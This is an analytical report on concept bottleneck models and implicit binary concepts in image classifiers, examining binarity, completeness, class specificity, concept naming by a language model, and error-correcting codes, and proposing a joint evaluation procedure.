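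Accuracy can even rise when a model stops using a relevant concept. Knees were barely visible in the pictures, so the CBM detected them no better than chance. When the researchers forced the head to ignore knees, accuracy before corrections improved because the head no longer relied on random values. But correcting all the concepts added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, and the unrestricted model was more accurate after corrections. Comparing the two models only before corrections would have favored the one with less complete concepts.

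### Models that receive their own answers

The researchers also tested three concept lists with automatic labels. For the first, CLIP labeled the 12 concepts that included the foot subtypes. A language model chose the concepts for the second, and the third consisted of single words that CLIP had ranked. The models for these lists were label-free CBMs, whose heads use graded scores.

Correcting their concepts made these models less accurate. When CLIP had labeled the concepts, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after all corrections, hardly better than a coin toss.

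To find out why, the researchers repeated the corrections using each model's own answers. For example, they marked a concept as present if the model had assigned it a probability of 0.7 and absent if it had assigned 0.3, so no concept switched between present and absent. The table shows the change in accuracy on the corrected robots, in percentage points, averaged over corrections of up to one, up to three and all concepts.

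| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| With six foot subtypes | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| With six foot subtypes, labeled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Chosen by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The standard CBM in the first two rows lost no accuracy when it received its own predicted concept values, and true values improved its accuracy a great deal. The label-free models lost most or all of the same accuracy whether they received true values or their own predictions. False concept values can't explain a loss that occurs when the values stay the same. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on information in the exact scores, which any correction erases.

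Part of the loss may come from how the corrections were encoded. In a label-free CBM, "present" and "absent" were set to the 95th and 5th percentiles of the training scores. A head trained mostly on moderate scores may handle a row of such extreme ones badly, even if it did not depend on leaked information. Retraining the head on the two values would distinguish this explanation from leakage. In either case, the accuracy of the graded model does not carry over to a binary version of the same concepts.

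A test with photographs of 25 bird species from CUB gave a more extreme result, though from a single run. A label-free CBM classified 84.8% of the images correctly, compared with 39.6% for a CBM trained on the annotators' labels. When the researchers corrected every concept to its true value, the label-free model's accuracy fell to 44.5% and the other model's rose to 70.6%.

A soft model's accuracy does not show that its binary concepts suffice. Testing whether they do requires rounding the concepts, switching off any side channel, retraining a simple head on the rounded values and measuring its accuracy on new images. Park and colleagues' networks do not need this conversion, so their accuracy is evidence that the whole set of several hundred concepts is task-complete. Comparing these concepts with the same number of random binary directions in the same network would show how much of that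 accuracy depends on which concepts the network learned.

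## Whether consistency within a class shows that a concept means something

A network's accuracy is little evidence of what each of its concepts stands for, since even random phrases can support accurate predictions. Park and colleagues therefore also check whether each concept behaves consistently within a class, and they treat consistency as a sign that the concept is meaningful. Consistency does show that a concept is related to the classes, but the concept may not correspond to anything a person could see in the photograph.

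### Two tests of consistency

In the first test, on the deer images in CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that most units switched on for either almost all of the images or almost none. Histograms for the other nine classes looked similar.

The ordinary network used for comparison had the same proportions of zeros and ones as the new network. This matters because a unit that is rarely on has a share near 0 in every class, even if it has nothing to do with the classes. If the proportions matched unit by unit, such units would appear near 0 in both histograms. Only the new network's shares clustered at the ends, so rare units alone can't explain the result.

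The second test measures what Park and colleagues call concept accuracy. For each unit, they trained a simple classifier to predict the unit's value from the true class label alone, then averaged the accuracy over all units. The best prediction for each class is the unit's more common value in that class, so concept accuracy is the average share of images whose value matches the majority in their class.

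| Last layer of WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed function | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| Sigmoid, scale 100 | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Straight-through estimator | 89.7% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary network, median threshold | 88.4% | 70.8% |

These figures make the difference between the two histograms look smaller. If a network's shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its concept accuracy would be 75%. The ordinary network reached 88.4% on CIFAR-10, so its features were fairly consistent within classes. On that dataset, the heavy-tailed function strengthened a tendency that training for classification produces anyway.

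### Correcting for rare and constant concepts

Concept accuracy has a serious weakness, because a unit can score well without being related to the classes. A unit that fires at random on 5% of images scores 95%, since always guessing "off" is right 95% of the time. A unit that never changes scores 100%. Park and colleagues reason that a concept is probably meaningful if the class label predicts it, but here the label doesn't help predict either unit.

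A better measure would ask how much the label improves the prediction. One candidate is the share of a concept's entropy that the label removes:

corrected score = I(C; Y) / H(C) = 1 − H(C | Y) / H(C)

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient. Using it here is my suggestion, not Park and colleagues'. The score is 0 for a unit that fires at random and 1 for a unit whose value the class determines completely. It is undefined for a constant unit, which has no uncertainty to remove, so such units are best left out.

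In the example with four animals, "maned" has a concept accuracy of 87.5%, because it divides only the lions. A unit that fires at random on one photograph in eight has the same concept accuracy. The corrected score is 0.74 for "maned" and 0 for the random unit.

The published averages only limit the corrected score to a range. Suppose each unit is on for half of all images, and its value differs from the majority value in the image's class for a share q of images. The uncertainty about the unit that remains once the class is known is smallest, at 2q bits, if all these differences fall in classes that are split evenly. It is largest if every class has the same share of differences, and then equals the entropy of a binary variable that is 1 with probability q.

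| Network and dataset | Concept accuracy | Range of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 0.48 to 0.77 |
| Heavy-tailed, CIFAR-100 | 84.6% | 0.38 to 0.69 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | 70.8% | 0.13 to 0.42 |

A median threshold should switch each unit of the ordinary network on for about half of the images. The heavy-tailed network's units are assumed to be on about half the time too, which the even split among deer makes plausible. If they were on much more or much less often, the network's scores would be lower. Under this assumption, the heavy-tailed network keeps its advantage after the correction. On CIFAR-100, however, the class may leave up to about 60% of a typical concept's uncertainty unexplained, which is more than a reader might expect from a concept accuracy of 84.6%.

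The corrected score needs many images per class. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, and with so few, a unit that fires at random will fire more often for some species than for others. A random unit that fires for 5% of the photographs would score about 0.1 instead of 0. Recomputing the score with shuffled class labels would show how much to subtract.

### Consistent but not confined to one class

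The Hannover group's Class-Independence measures how far a feature's activation spreads over several classes. It seems to conflict with class specificity, because it penalizes concepts that depend on a single class, while class specificity rewards concepts that depend on the class. For a binary unit, the formula that Zimmermann and colleagues give reduces to 1 minus the share of the images switching the unit on that come from the most common class among them. With ten equally common classes, the measures compare as follows.

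| Unit | Concept accuracy | Corrected score | Class-Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for exactly one class | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| On for exactly five classes | 100% | 1 | 0.8 |
| On for a random 5% of images | 95% | 0 | 0.9 |

A unit that is on for exactly five classes does well on both measures, so the two demands are compatible. Class-Independence identifies the class detector, which has a perfect consistency score, and the corrected score identifies the random unit, which has the highest Class-Independence of the three. Class-Independence is even worse at detecting noise when there are many classes. On CUB, a unit that is on for exactly 100 of the 200 species scores 0.99, and a random unit scores 0.995.

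A unit can satisfy both demands and still mean nothing to a person. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A unit that is on for cats, deer, frogs, ships and trucks would score as well as any other, although nobody has a word for what these classes have in common. To find out whether a concept means something, someone must try to name it and then check the name.

### Names from lists of species

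Park and colleagues use GPT-5, a language model, to name their concepts. They give it only two lists of class names, one for "on" and one for "off", without any photographs, and ask it to state what distinguishes the lists and briefly justify the answer.

A class can appear on both lists because one image is enough to put it on either. Park and colleagues leave out images with intermediate outputs, but this removes too few to prevent the overlap. On CIFAR-10, 3.9% of values differed from the majority of their class, while only 1.6% of outputs were not close to 0 or 1, so at least 2.3% of values differed from the majority and had outputs close to 0 or 1. At the same rate on CUB, a species with 30 photographs would have about a 50% chance of appearing on both lists, if these values were spread evenly. Assigning each species to the list that fits most of its photographs would avoid the overlap.

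Park and colleagues applied the method to the five units with the largest absolute weights for Bewick's wren in their ViT model. The table lists the shortened names they report, the usual values for this species, and the values for one misclassified photograph.

| Unit | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | Usual value | Misclassified photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Aquatic | Terrestrial | 1 | 1 |
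| 186 | Stout or conical bill | Hooked or spear-like bill | 1 | 0 |
| 690 | Dense shrubland | Open grassland | 0 | 1 |
| 153 | Extracts food | Snatches food | 0 | 1 |
| 217 | Yellow plumage | Other plumage | 1 | 0 |

The names for unit 135 agree well with the 20 photographs that Park and colleagues show, which they find notable because the language model had only text. But a language model can learn from text where most bird species live, so it can label a list dominated by seabirds and ducks "aquatic" without any information about what the network detects. The unit might respond to webbed feet, a body shape or water in the background. Testing it on images of seabirds pasted onto forest backgrounds would help to separate these possibilities.

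### Reasons that fit either value

The explanations for the wren's values are loose. Unit 153 supposedly separates birds that snatch exposed food with light, precise bills from birds that crush, drill or probe for hidden food. Park and colleagues say that the wren belongs to the second group because it prefers dense, brushy habitats, but that is a reason about habitat, not feeding. They explain the value of unit 186 by saying that the wren's slender bill suits catching small insects. That reason would fit the first group of unit 153 just as well, so it could have justified the opposite value if unit 153 had been on for wrens.

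The account of unit 217 has a similar problem. The name contrasts yellow plumage with blue, red, gray, black and brown. Park and colleagues add that the unit is on for the wren because the bird's primary color is not black and its wings are not orange. But the unit is also on for black birds, so not being black doesn't explain why it is on for the wren.

In the misclassified photograph, the names of two units contradict each other. Unit 186 is off, which indicates a bill built for force, such as a seed-cracking cone or a chisel. Unit 153 is on, which indicates a light bill for snatching exposed food. No bird has both kinds of bill, so either at least one name is wrong for this photograph, or one of the units has the wrong value, which a reader can't detect from its name.

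Park and colleagues explain the error by saying that the bird appears to have a stout bill and yellow plumage and to be in open grassland. These properties are visible, and the explanation may be right about them. But it leaves out unit 153, whose value also changed and whose name describes a behavior that a photograph of a perched bird can't show. It also assumes that these units caused the error. The four that changed have weights between 0.084 and 0.094, so together they can shift the wren's score by at most about 0.36, and the network has hundreds of other units. Restoring the four values and recomputing the head's answer would test the explanation directly.

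Other models also have concept names that go beyond the image. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that works from written image captions, and compares its concepts for CUB photographs with those of earlier models. The researchers tagged some of the earlier models' concepts as not matching the bird shown and others as impossible to verify by looking. They judged only a few examples, and the concepts came from competing methods, so the comparison shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

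### What random lists would show

The prompt is worded as if some attribute distinguishes the two groups, and a language model will usually supply one. A control would give the model two random lists of species, the same lengths as the real ones, with the same prompt. If its answers sounded as specific and confident as those for the real lists, a plausible name would not be evidence that a unit has a meaning.

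Comparing how convincing the names sound would still be subjective. A stricter test would withhold some species from the lists, then have a second model sort them into on and off using only the name. Suppose it sorts 40 withheld species, half of them on and half off. Guessing would get 20 right on average, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A name derived from random lists should do no better than guessing, while a good name for a real unit should do much better.

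Random lists might make the test too easy to pass, because related species look alike and probably share many of the network's values. If a unit is on for most warblers and off for most gulls, any of the many differences between these families would separate the withheld species well. Drawing whole families at random would give a fairer comparison. Even a name that passed would only describe the species on the list, and the unit could be responding to some other property of those species.

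A related experiment suggests that such controls matter. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether a unit's name depends on the labeled images used to choose it. They used NetDissect, which names a unit after a labeled concept that strongly activates it. They applied it to a scene-recognition network twice, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle".

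The network was the same both times, so the differences came from the naming. Some units may respond to several things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's name from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other. NetDissect at least uses images. Lists of class names give a language model less evidence and more freedom to fill the gaps with what it learned in training.

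The same researchers questioned whether networks recognize concepts before classes, as concept-based explanations suggest. They trained simple classifiers to recognize the concepts from a standard network's features, and compared how well these did with how well the models under study recognized the classes. The concepts were much harder to learn than the classes, both for scenes and on CUB. For example, the explanation for the class "bathroom" was "toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub, screen door", and each of these was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A unit with a consistent value for wrens may likewise respond to the whole wren rather than to its bill.

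People can check names against the photographs, but they often disagree. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers an image with explanations from two concept bottleneck models and asked which explanation was more useful. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on 31.4% of the pairs, compared with about 16% if they had chosen among the four possible answers at random, and no two agreed on 12.1%. A human check of implicit concepts would therefore need several judges per name.

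### What consistent concepts leave out

Many visible properties vary within a species. Males and females may differ in plumage, young birds may lack the adults' colors, and a bird may be flying, swimming or facing away from the camera. A unit that detected flight perfectly would have a clear meaning but would fail class specificity, because most species appear both in flight and at rest. Its corrected score would also be low, since the score measures only how a concept relates to the classes. Consistency within a class is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a concept to mean something.

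The summer tanager, one of the species in CUB, illustrates the conflict. Adult males are red and females are mostly yellow. If unit 217 tracks yellow plumage, it should be on for females and off for males, so it can't be consistent within this species. If it has the same value for all summer tanagers, it tracks something other than the yellow that a person sees. Similar tests would work for other names, using species in which the named property varies. A unit deserves its name if its value changes with that property from photograph to photograph, rather than with the species.

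### Labels that build in consistency

The standard CUB labels impose the same kind of consistency on models with named concepts, because they come from a majority vote within each species. Koh and colleagues introduced the vote partly because crowdworkers used similar labels inconsistently, some calling a belly red and others reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues described the result as an approximation.

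*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) examines how voted labels affect predictions for birds that differ from the majority of their species. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. A model trained on the voted labels tended to predict black underparts even for the white birds, and it relied on this false value to recognize the species. If a user corrected the value to white, the model could misidentify the species. Shin and colleagues warn that the same would happen with concepts that describe people. If most physicians in a dataset were white, a model might recognize an Asian person as a physician only if it first predicted the wrong race.

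Pose causes a similar problem. When a bird's wing is hidden, one might mark "black wings" as absent. Shin and colleagues set such invisible attributes to 0 in photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The error rate rose as they changed more attributes, reaching over seven times its original value. The head had learned the attributes black terns generally have rather than those visible in each photograph.

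Saralajew and colleagues found that in nearly two thirds of the cases where the voted labels and the original annotations disagree, the annotator saw an attribute that the voted label marks as absent. The vote therefore removes attributes that annotators saw in individual birds, correctly or not, more often than it adds attributes that a photograph does not show.

The mismatch changes what high concept accuracy means. A model that recognized the species and looked up its attributes in a table would be 100% accurate on the voted labels without examining the bird's bill or wings. If the original annotations were right, a model that reported exactly what each photograph shows would reach only about 82%, the rate at which the two sets of labels agree. A standard CBM trained on the voted labels matched 94.8% of them, but only 81.1% of the annotations of individual photographs. Some of the annotations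 are wrong, so 82% is not a strict limit, but a model can hardly get close to 95% without using cues to the species.

A CBM trained on the original annotations still tends to predict the concept labels of a typical bird. It agreed with 80.0% of the original annotations and 84.1% of the voted labels, although it was not trained on the voted labels. Training averages out the annotators' random errors, which would raise agreement with the majority. It may also average out real differences between birds, and the two figures are not enough to separate these effects.

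Classifiers given only the original annotations identified the species in at most 37.5% of cases, whereas the voted labels of 112 attributes identify it every time. Much of the apparent power of named concepts to identify species on CUB therefore comes from the vote.

### Looking at the head to predict the tail

If a concept is the same for every bird of a species, a model can predict it from any part of the bird that identifies the species. Margeloiu and colleagues reported signs of this in 2021. They mapped the pixels that influenced each concept in a CBM, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. They suspected that such maps might be unreliable for this purpose, so the finding was only suggestive.

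Saralajew and colleagues avoided the maps by building a model in which every concept score comes from a single square of 33 by 33 pixels. The highest-scoring square shows exactly where the evidence is. They trained one version on the voted labels and another on the original annotations, and measured how often the square was close to the body part the concept describes.

| Part described | Voted labels | Original annotations |
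|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on the voted labels, the model often used the bird's head to predict the color of the belly or the pattern of the wings, because the head is the best clue to the species. It did this much less when trained on the original annotations, though neither version located tails or legs well. Both versions had the same design, so the difference comes from the labels.

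The small squares also made the concepts less informative about the species. A linear classifier identified the species from the concept scores in 43% of photographs, compared with 72% when the scores came from a ResNet-50 that uses the whole image. The ResNet also predicted the voted concepts better, at 95.8% compared with 90.4%. The networks may differ in more than the size of the area they use, but the result suggests that cues from across the image raise both percentages, whether or not the model uses the right part.

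Saralajew and colleagues tested models that process the whole image by blurring the part that a concept describes and measuring the change in the concept's score. In a concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user who inspected the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

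Implicit concepts do not depend on the voted labels, because Park and colleagues train only on the species. But every photograph of a species has the same species label, so training on it does not favor the named part over any other clue. The blurring test would work for these concepts too. If unit 186 represents the shape of the bill, hiding the bill should often change the unit's value, and hiding the tail should not.

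## How the three criteria limit one another

A unit whose value depends only on the species can't record how the bird in a particular photograph differs from others of its species. When a whole layer of such units is also binary and complete, its concepts amount to a code for the class. Park and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The examples, derivations and rough calculations below are this report's own unless attributed to a named source.

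### Two criteria without the third

Concepts can be binary and class-specific but still incomplete, like "striped" and "has a trunk" in the four-animal example. A unit that is always off is the extreme case, since it carries no information.

Class-specific and complete concepts need not be binary. Suppose a single feature c has the value 1 for every zebra, 2 for every tiger, 3 for every lion and 4 for every elephant. A linear head with these scores is always right:

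- zebra: c − 0.5
- tiger: 2c − 2
- lion: 3c − 4.5
- elephant: 4c − 8

For a tiger, the scores are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0.

Binary and complete concepts need not be class-specific. The simplest example is a complete set with an extra unit for "faces left", which the head does not use. But even concepts necessary for classification can vary within a class. Suppose every photograph of one bird species shows at least two of three marks, and every photograph of another species shows at most one. If all the possible combinations are equally common, each mark is visible in 75% of the first species' photographs and 25% of the second's. A head that counts the marks classifies every photograph correctly, and removing any one mark would reduce its accuracy to 75%.

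Park and colleagues' tests of sigmoids on CIFAR-10 also show that a model can do better on one criterion and worse on another. At a scale of 1,000, almost all outputs were close to 0 or 1, but concept accuracy was only 73.8%. At a scale of 10, very few outputs were close to 0 or 1, but concept accuracy after rounding was 91.2%.

### What follows when all three hold exactly

Suppose the concepts are exactly class-specific. Every image of class k then has the same value for concept j, which we can call m_j(k). The whole list of concept values is therefore a function of the label:

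C = m(Y), where m(k) = (m_1(k), …, m_N(k))

This step doesn't depend on binarity, which only turns the list into a string of zeros and ones.

If the concepts are also complete, in the strict sense that the head labels every image correctly, each class must have its own string, or code word. If two classes shared a string, the head would give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. "Striped" and "is a cat" form such a code for the four animals: 10 for zebras, 11 for tigers, 01 for lions and 00 for elephants.

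Conversely, if every class has its own code word, a linear head is always enough. It can use the score

s_k = 2 Σ_j m_j(k) c_j − Σ_j m_j(k)

which is highest for the class whose code word differs from the concept values in the fewest places.

Entropy shows what such a code leaves out. For the concepts taken together,

H(C) = I(C; Y) + H(C | Y)

The first term on the right is the information the concepts carry about the class. The second is whatever else they carry, such as pose, sex or lighting. Exact completeness makes the first term equal to H(Y), and exact class specificity makes the second zero. If both hold and there are 200 equally common species, the concepts carry log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, however many units the layer has. Two photographs of one species then give the head identical inputs, so the user sees the same explanation for both.

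Some networks come close to this limit. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, added a small linear layer before the classifier and penalized the squared size of that layer's outputs. The penalty pulls all outputs toward zero, while the classification error keeps the classes apart. With a strong penalty, all images of a class collapsed to nearly the same point. Each unit took one of two opposite values, so the classes sat at corners of a hypercube. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli wanted robust classifiers rather than readable ones, and don't explain why the points settle at corners. They note that this arrangement has the lowest entropy that still lets the network distinguish the classes.

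Ordinary training tends to have a similar effect. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes earlier work by Davel and colleagues, who recorded which units of a simple network were on for each training image. Almost every image had its own pattern in the early layers, but most images of a class shared a pattern in the deeper layers.

Units that are even slightly inconsistent within a class could carry a great deal of information besides the class. On CIFAR-10, 3.9% of the values in Park and colleagues' WideResNet differed from the majority in their class. A binary value that differs this often has an entropy of at most 0.24 bits once the class is known. The 384 units in the network's last layer could therefore carry up to 91 bits beyond the class, which itself takes only 3.3 bits. The true amount is probably much smaller, because units that differ together carry less information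 than units that differ independently.

A designer could also relax consistency by giving some classes more than one code word. *Binary Stochastic Representations for Large Multi-class Classification* (2019) describes a network that learns binary codes and a table mapping them to classes, with a penalty that favors fewer, more compact codes. With a weak enough penalty, such a model could keep separate codes for the red male and the yellow female summer tanager. If the sexes were equally common, this would add only one bit for that species.

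### Mistakes require inconsistency

The head always gives the same answer for the same concept values. If it labels one photograph of a wren correctly and another wrongly, the two must differ in at least one concept. A perfectly class-specific model would therefore get each class either entirely right or entirely wrong. To reach the 77.3% accuracy of Park and colleagues' WideResNet on CUB, it would have to recognize every photograph of about 155 species and none of the other 45.

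The concepts can still be perfectly consistent with the predicted class. A misclassified wren would then have the complete code word of another species, and its explanation would only restate the wrong answer. To measure how far a model is from this case, one can replace the true label with the prediction Ŷ. Since the concepts determine the prediction,

H(C) = H(Ŷ) + H(C | Ŷ)

The last term is what a user can learn from the concepts beyond the predicted label.

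In Park and colleagues' network, that term is probably not zero. The network misclassified 3.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the share of inconsistent values was also 3.9%. If each unit is on for half of the classes, the code words of two classes differ on average in five ninths of the units. If every misclassified image took on the full code word of the wrong class, these images would account for about 2.2 of the 3.9 percentage points of inconsistent values. The other 1.7 points would come from correctly classified images, with about seven inconsistent units per image. Those units might reflect something about the individual photograph, or they might be noise.

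Park and colleagues use such departures from a species' usual values to explain why the Bewick's wren was misclassified. More consistent concepts are easier to name from lists of classes, but they leave fewer departures for a user to inspect.

### How many bits a code needs

Seven bits have only 128 combinations, so 200 classes need at least eight. An 8-bit code leaves little room for error. If each bit is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right in 92.3% of images (0.99⁸).

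A longer code can correct mistakes if its code words are far enough apart. The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of places in which they differ. If the smallest distance is d, choosing the nearest code word corrects any

⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Correcting one error therefore requires a distance of three. Each code word must also have exclusive use of every string that differs from it in one place. With 11 bits, 200 classes would need 200 × 12 = 2,400 strings, but there are only 2,048. Twelve bits are enough. All 12 are right in 88.6% of images and exactly one is wrong in another 10.7%, so the code succeeds 99.4% of the time.

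The table adds the Golay code, a well-known 23-bit code that corrects three errors.

| Code for 200 classes | Errors corrected | Success with 1% error per bit | Success with 5% error per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0 | 92.3% | 66.3% |
| 12 bits | 1 | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| 23 bits | 3 | 99.99% | 97.4% |

A model with a long code can be very accurate even if its individual concepts are not, so completeness does not guarantee that each concept is reliable.

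Machine learning researchers have used such codes for decades. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, published in the 1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri assigned each class a code word, trained one yes-or-no classifier for each bit and chose the class whose code word was nearest to the classifiers' combined output. They wanted the rows of the code table, one for each class, to be far apart. They also wanted the columns, one for each bit, to be neither similar nor opposite, because classifiers that learn similar distinctions make similar mistakes.

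Codes with readable bits did worse. One handmade six-bit code for digits used properties such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". Its code words for 4 and 5 differed in only one bit, so a single error could turn one digit into the other. Dietterich and Bakiri explain that designers of meaningful codes often add a property just to separate two classes, which leaves those classes one bit apart. Class detectors are hardly better, because any two of their code words differ in exactly two bits, which is too few to correct an error.

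The researchers compared these designs on a task in which a program learns to pronounce English letters in context. The table shows the share of letters pronounced correctly.

| Code | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful bits | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| One bit per class | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| Error-correcting code | 74.3% | 74.9% |

The meaningful code was less accurate than the error-correcting one by 7.6 points with decision trees and by 3.4 points with neural networks. These models were much weaker than today's. The smaller gap for neural networks suggests that the loss in accuracy depends on how well the learner can adapt to the code.

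### Redundancy in real networks

Park and colleagues' networks have far more units than a minimal code requires, and recent experiments show why a minimal code would be risky. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) classified ImageNet photographs using fixed features from a ResNet-50. With 256 classes, the minimal 8-bit code misclassified 87.1% of the images. A code with one classifier for every pair of classes, each separating that pair from the rest, misclassified 12.8% but needed 32,640 classifiers.

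All 256 strings of the short code were in use, so any wrong bit produced a wrong label. If the errors were independent, each bit would have been right only about 77% of the time. A network trained together with its code should do better, because it can adapt its features to the distinctions each bit requires. The experiment shows the risk of imposing a short code on existing features, but it doesn't establish the lowest error such a code could have.

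More bits help only as long as their errors are at least partly independent. Kumoi and colleagues proved that if part of the error belongs to a class and affects every classifier that groups this class with others, the error rate stays above a fixed limit however long the code is. In tests with 12 classes from CIFAR-100, the excess error over the best reference fell from 5.1 points at a code distance of 1 to 0.09 points at about 85. Beyond a distance of about 36, the excess was smaller than the variation between runs. Another code did 0.2 points worse than the code it was compared with, although its distance was 2.5 to 4.5 times as large.

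All units in Park and colleagues' networks share one feature extractor, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The CIFAR-100 results support this, with 15.4% of unit values differing from the majority in their class. If each unit erred independently at this rate, and the code words of two classes differed in only 40 of the 384 units, at least 20 of those 40 would have to err for an image to be as close to the wrong code word as to the right one. That would happen in fewer than one image in a million, whereas the network misclassified about one in five. Its head weighs the units unequally, so the calculation is only approximate, but a gap this large shows that many units err together. Several hundred units therefore provide far fewer than several hundred independent pieces of evidence.

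### What redundancy costs a reader

The most obvious drawback is the number of concepts to name and check, many of which may be repetitions. Dietterich and Bakiri point out that k classes can be divided into two groups in at most 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 511 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ViT has 768 units in its last layer, so if all of them were perfectly class-specific, at least 257 would repeat another unit, be its exact opposite or never change.

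Redundancy also weakens interventions. Suppose a network uses the 23-bit code and gives a wren the code word of another species, which differs from the correct one in seven bits. If a user corrects three of those bits, the label doesn't change, because the wrong code word is still the nearest. Only the fourth correction changes it. The code removes the first three corrections just as it would remove random errors. With an 8-bit code, changing a single bit could be enough to change the label, whether the change is a correction or a mistake.

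Dietterich and Bakiri advised against error-correcting codes where people need to understand the model. In their decision trees for recognizing letters, each bit of a 207-bit code needed 1,606 leaves on average, compared with 242 for a bit that detected one letter. Arbitrary groups of classes are harder to describe than single classes, even if the resulting code is more accurate.

The choice of groups hardly mattered for accuracy. When the code words were randomly reassigned to the sounds in the pronunciation task, the five versions pronounced between 73.3% and 73.8% of the letters correctly. A learned code may therefore group classes in ways that have no natural name without losing accuracy.

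By contrast, QPM describes each species with five of 50 features, and Norrenbrock and colleagues note that it does not maximize the distance between classes, so similar classes can have similar descriptions. The two cowbirds that share four features differ in only two bits, so a mistake about either bit can decide the label. For error correction, the cowbirds' code words should be as far apart as those of a cowbird and a gull.

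Designers can also look for groups of classes that a network learns easily. *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2013) generates attributes automatically from a table of classes and attributes. The attributes are meant to separate the classes and be easy to learn, and neither aim requires them to have names. *Modeling Attributes from Category-Attribute Proportions*, also by Yu, Cao and colleagues, instead uses the proportion of each class that has an attribute. A table of proportions can record that half of the lions have manes, which a table of code words can't.

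### A joint test for one model

Because a model can meet one criterion and fail another, one should measure all three on the same version of the model. I propose the following procedure, which combines measures from earlier work with some new checks.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator sets the thresholds, such as an accuracy loss of at most one point. The evaluator then switches off any side channel, rounds the concepts and retrains a linear head on the training images. All measurements are made on test images that were not used for training or for naming the concepts. Each class should have at least 100 test images, which is true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not CUB. The evaluator needs to train both the model and the ordinary network several times to distinguish real differences from chance.

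| Property | What to measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Binarity | Accuracy and share of predictions that rounding changes | The same model before rounding |
| Completeness | Accuracy of the retrained head | An ordinary network, and the same number of random binary directions |
| Class specificity | Share of each concept's entropy that the label removes | The same score with shuffled labels, and an ordinary network's rounded features |
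| Sharing among classes | Class-Independence and the number of repeated or opposite units | An ordinary network's rounded features |
| Information beyond the prediction | How well the concepts reveal pose or sex among images with the same predicted class | The same test with shuffled pose or sex labels |
| Joint errors | Accuracy after shuffling each unit's values within each class | Accuracy with the original values |

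For class specificity, the thresholds for the ordinary network should make each of its units active as often as a matching unit in the model. Reporting every unit's score is also more useful than reporting only the average, because dozens of random units can go unnoticed in an average that includes a few hundred consistent ones.

To measure completeness for the model rather than for the task, one can also estimate the model completeness error that Kůr and colleagues define.

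The fifth row replaces a direct estimate of H(C | Ŷ), which is impractical for hundreds of units. Almost every image may have its own combination of values, and counting combinations among 1,000 images can never give an entropy above 10 bits. Testing for particular properties is easier but requires labels for individual photographs. CUB's original annotations could support a rough version of this test, despite their errors and the small number of photographs per species.

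The last row shows whether units go wrong on the same images. Shuffling a unit's values among images of the same class leaves its class specificity unchanged but breaks its connection with the other units. If accuracy rises sharply, many of the model's mistakes come from units going wrong at the same time, and adding similar units will probably not help. If accuracy falls, the head relies on combinations that vary within a class. In the example with three marks, accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%.

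None of these measurements shows that a concept means what its name suggests. That requires separate tests, such as predicting withheld species from the name or hiding the relevant part of the bird.

To find out how the criteria trade off in a particular model, researchers can change one design choice at a time and repeat the measurements.

| Choice | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| More concepts | Higher accuracy and some protection against errors | More names to check, more repetition and weaker interventions |
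| A steeper activation function | Outputs closer to 0 and 1 | Vanishing gradients, which can reduce both accuracy and consistency |
| Fewer features per class | Shorter explanations | Lower accuracy, and class detectors if the total number of features is large |
| A stronger penalty on the size of the features | Greater consistency within classes | Less information about the individual image |
| A larger side channel | Higher accuracy for the whole model | Predictions that depend less on the concepts |

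The number of concepts is the best choice to vary first, since Park and colleagues take it from the underlying network. On CUB, one could train versions with 8, 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 units and compare them with the full layer. If accuracy stopped rising at 50 units, for example, a reader could work with 50 names instead of several hundred. If it kept rising, the shuffling test would help show whether the additional units corrected independent errors. For each version, one should also count how many correct interventions are needed to fix a typical mistake, because two versions with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how easily a user can correct them.
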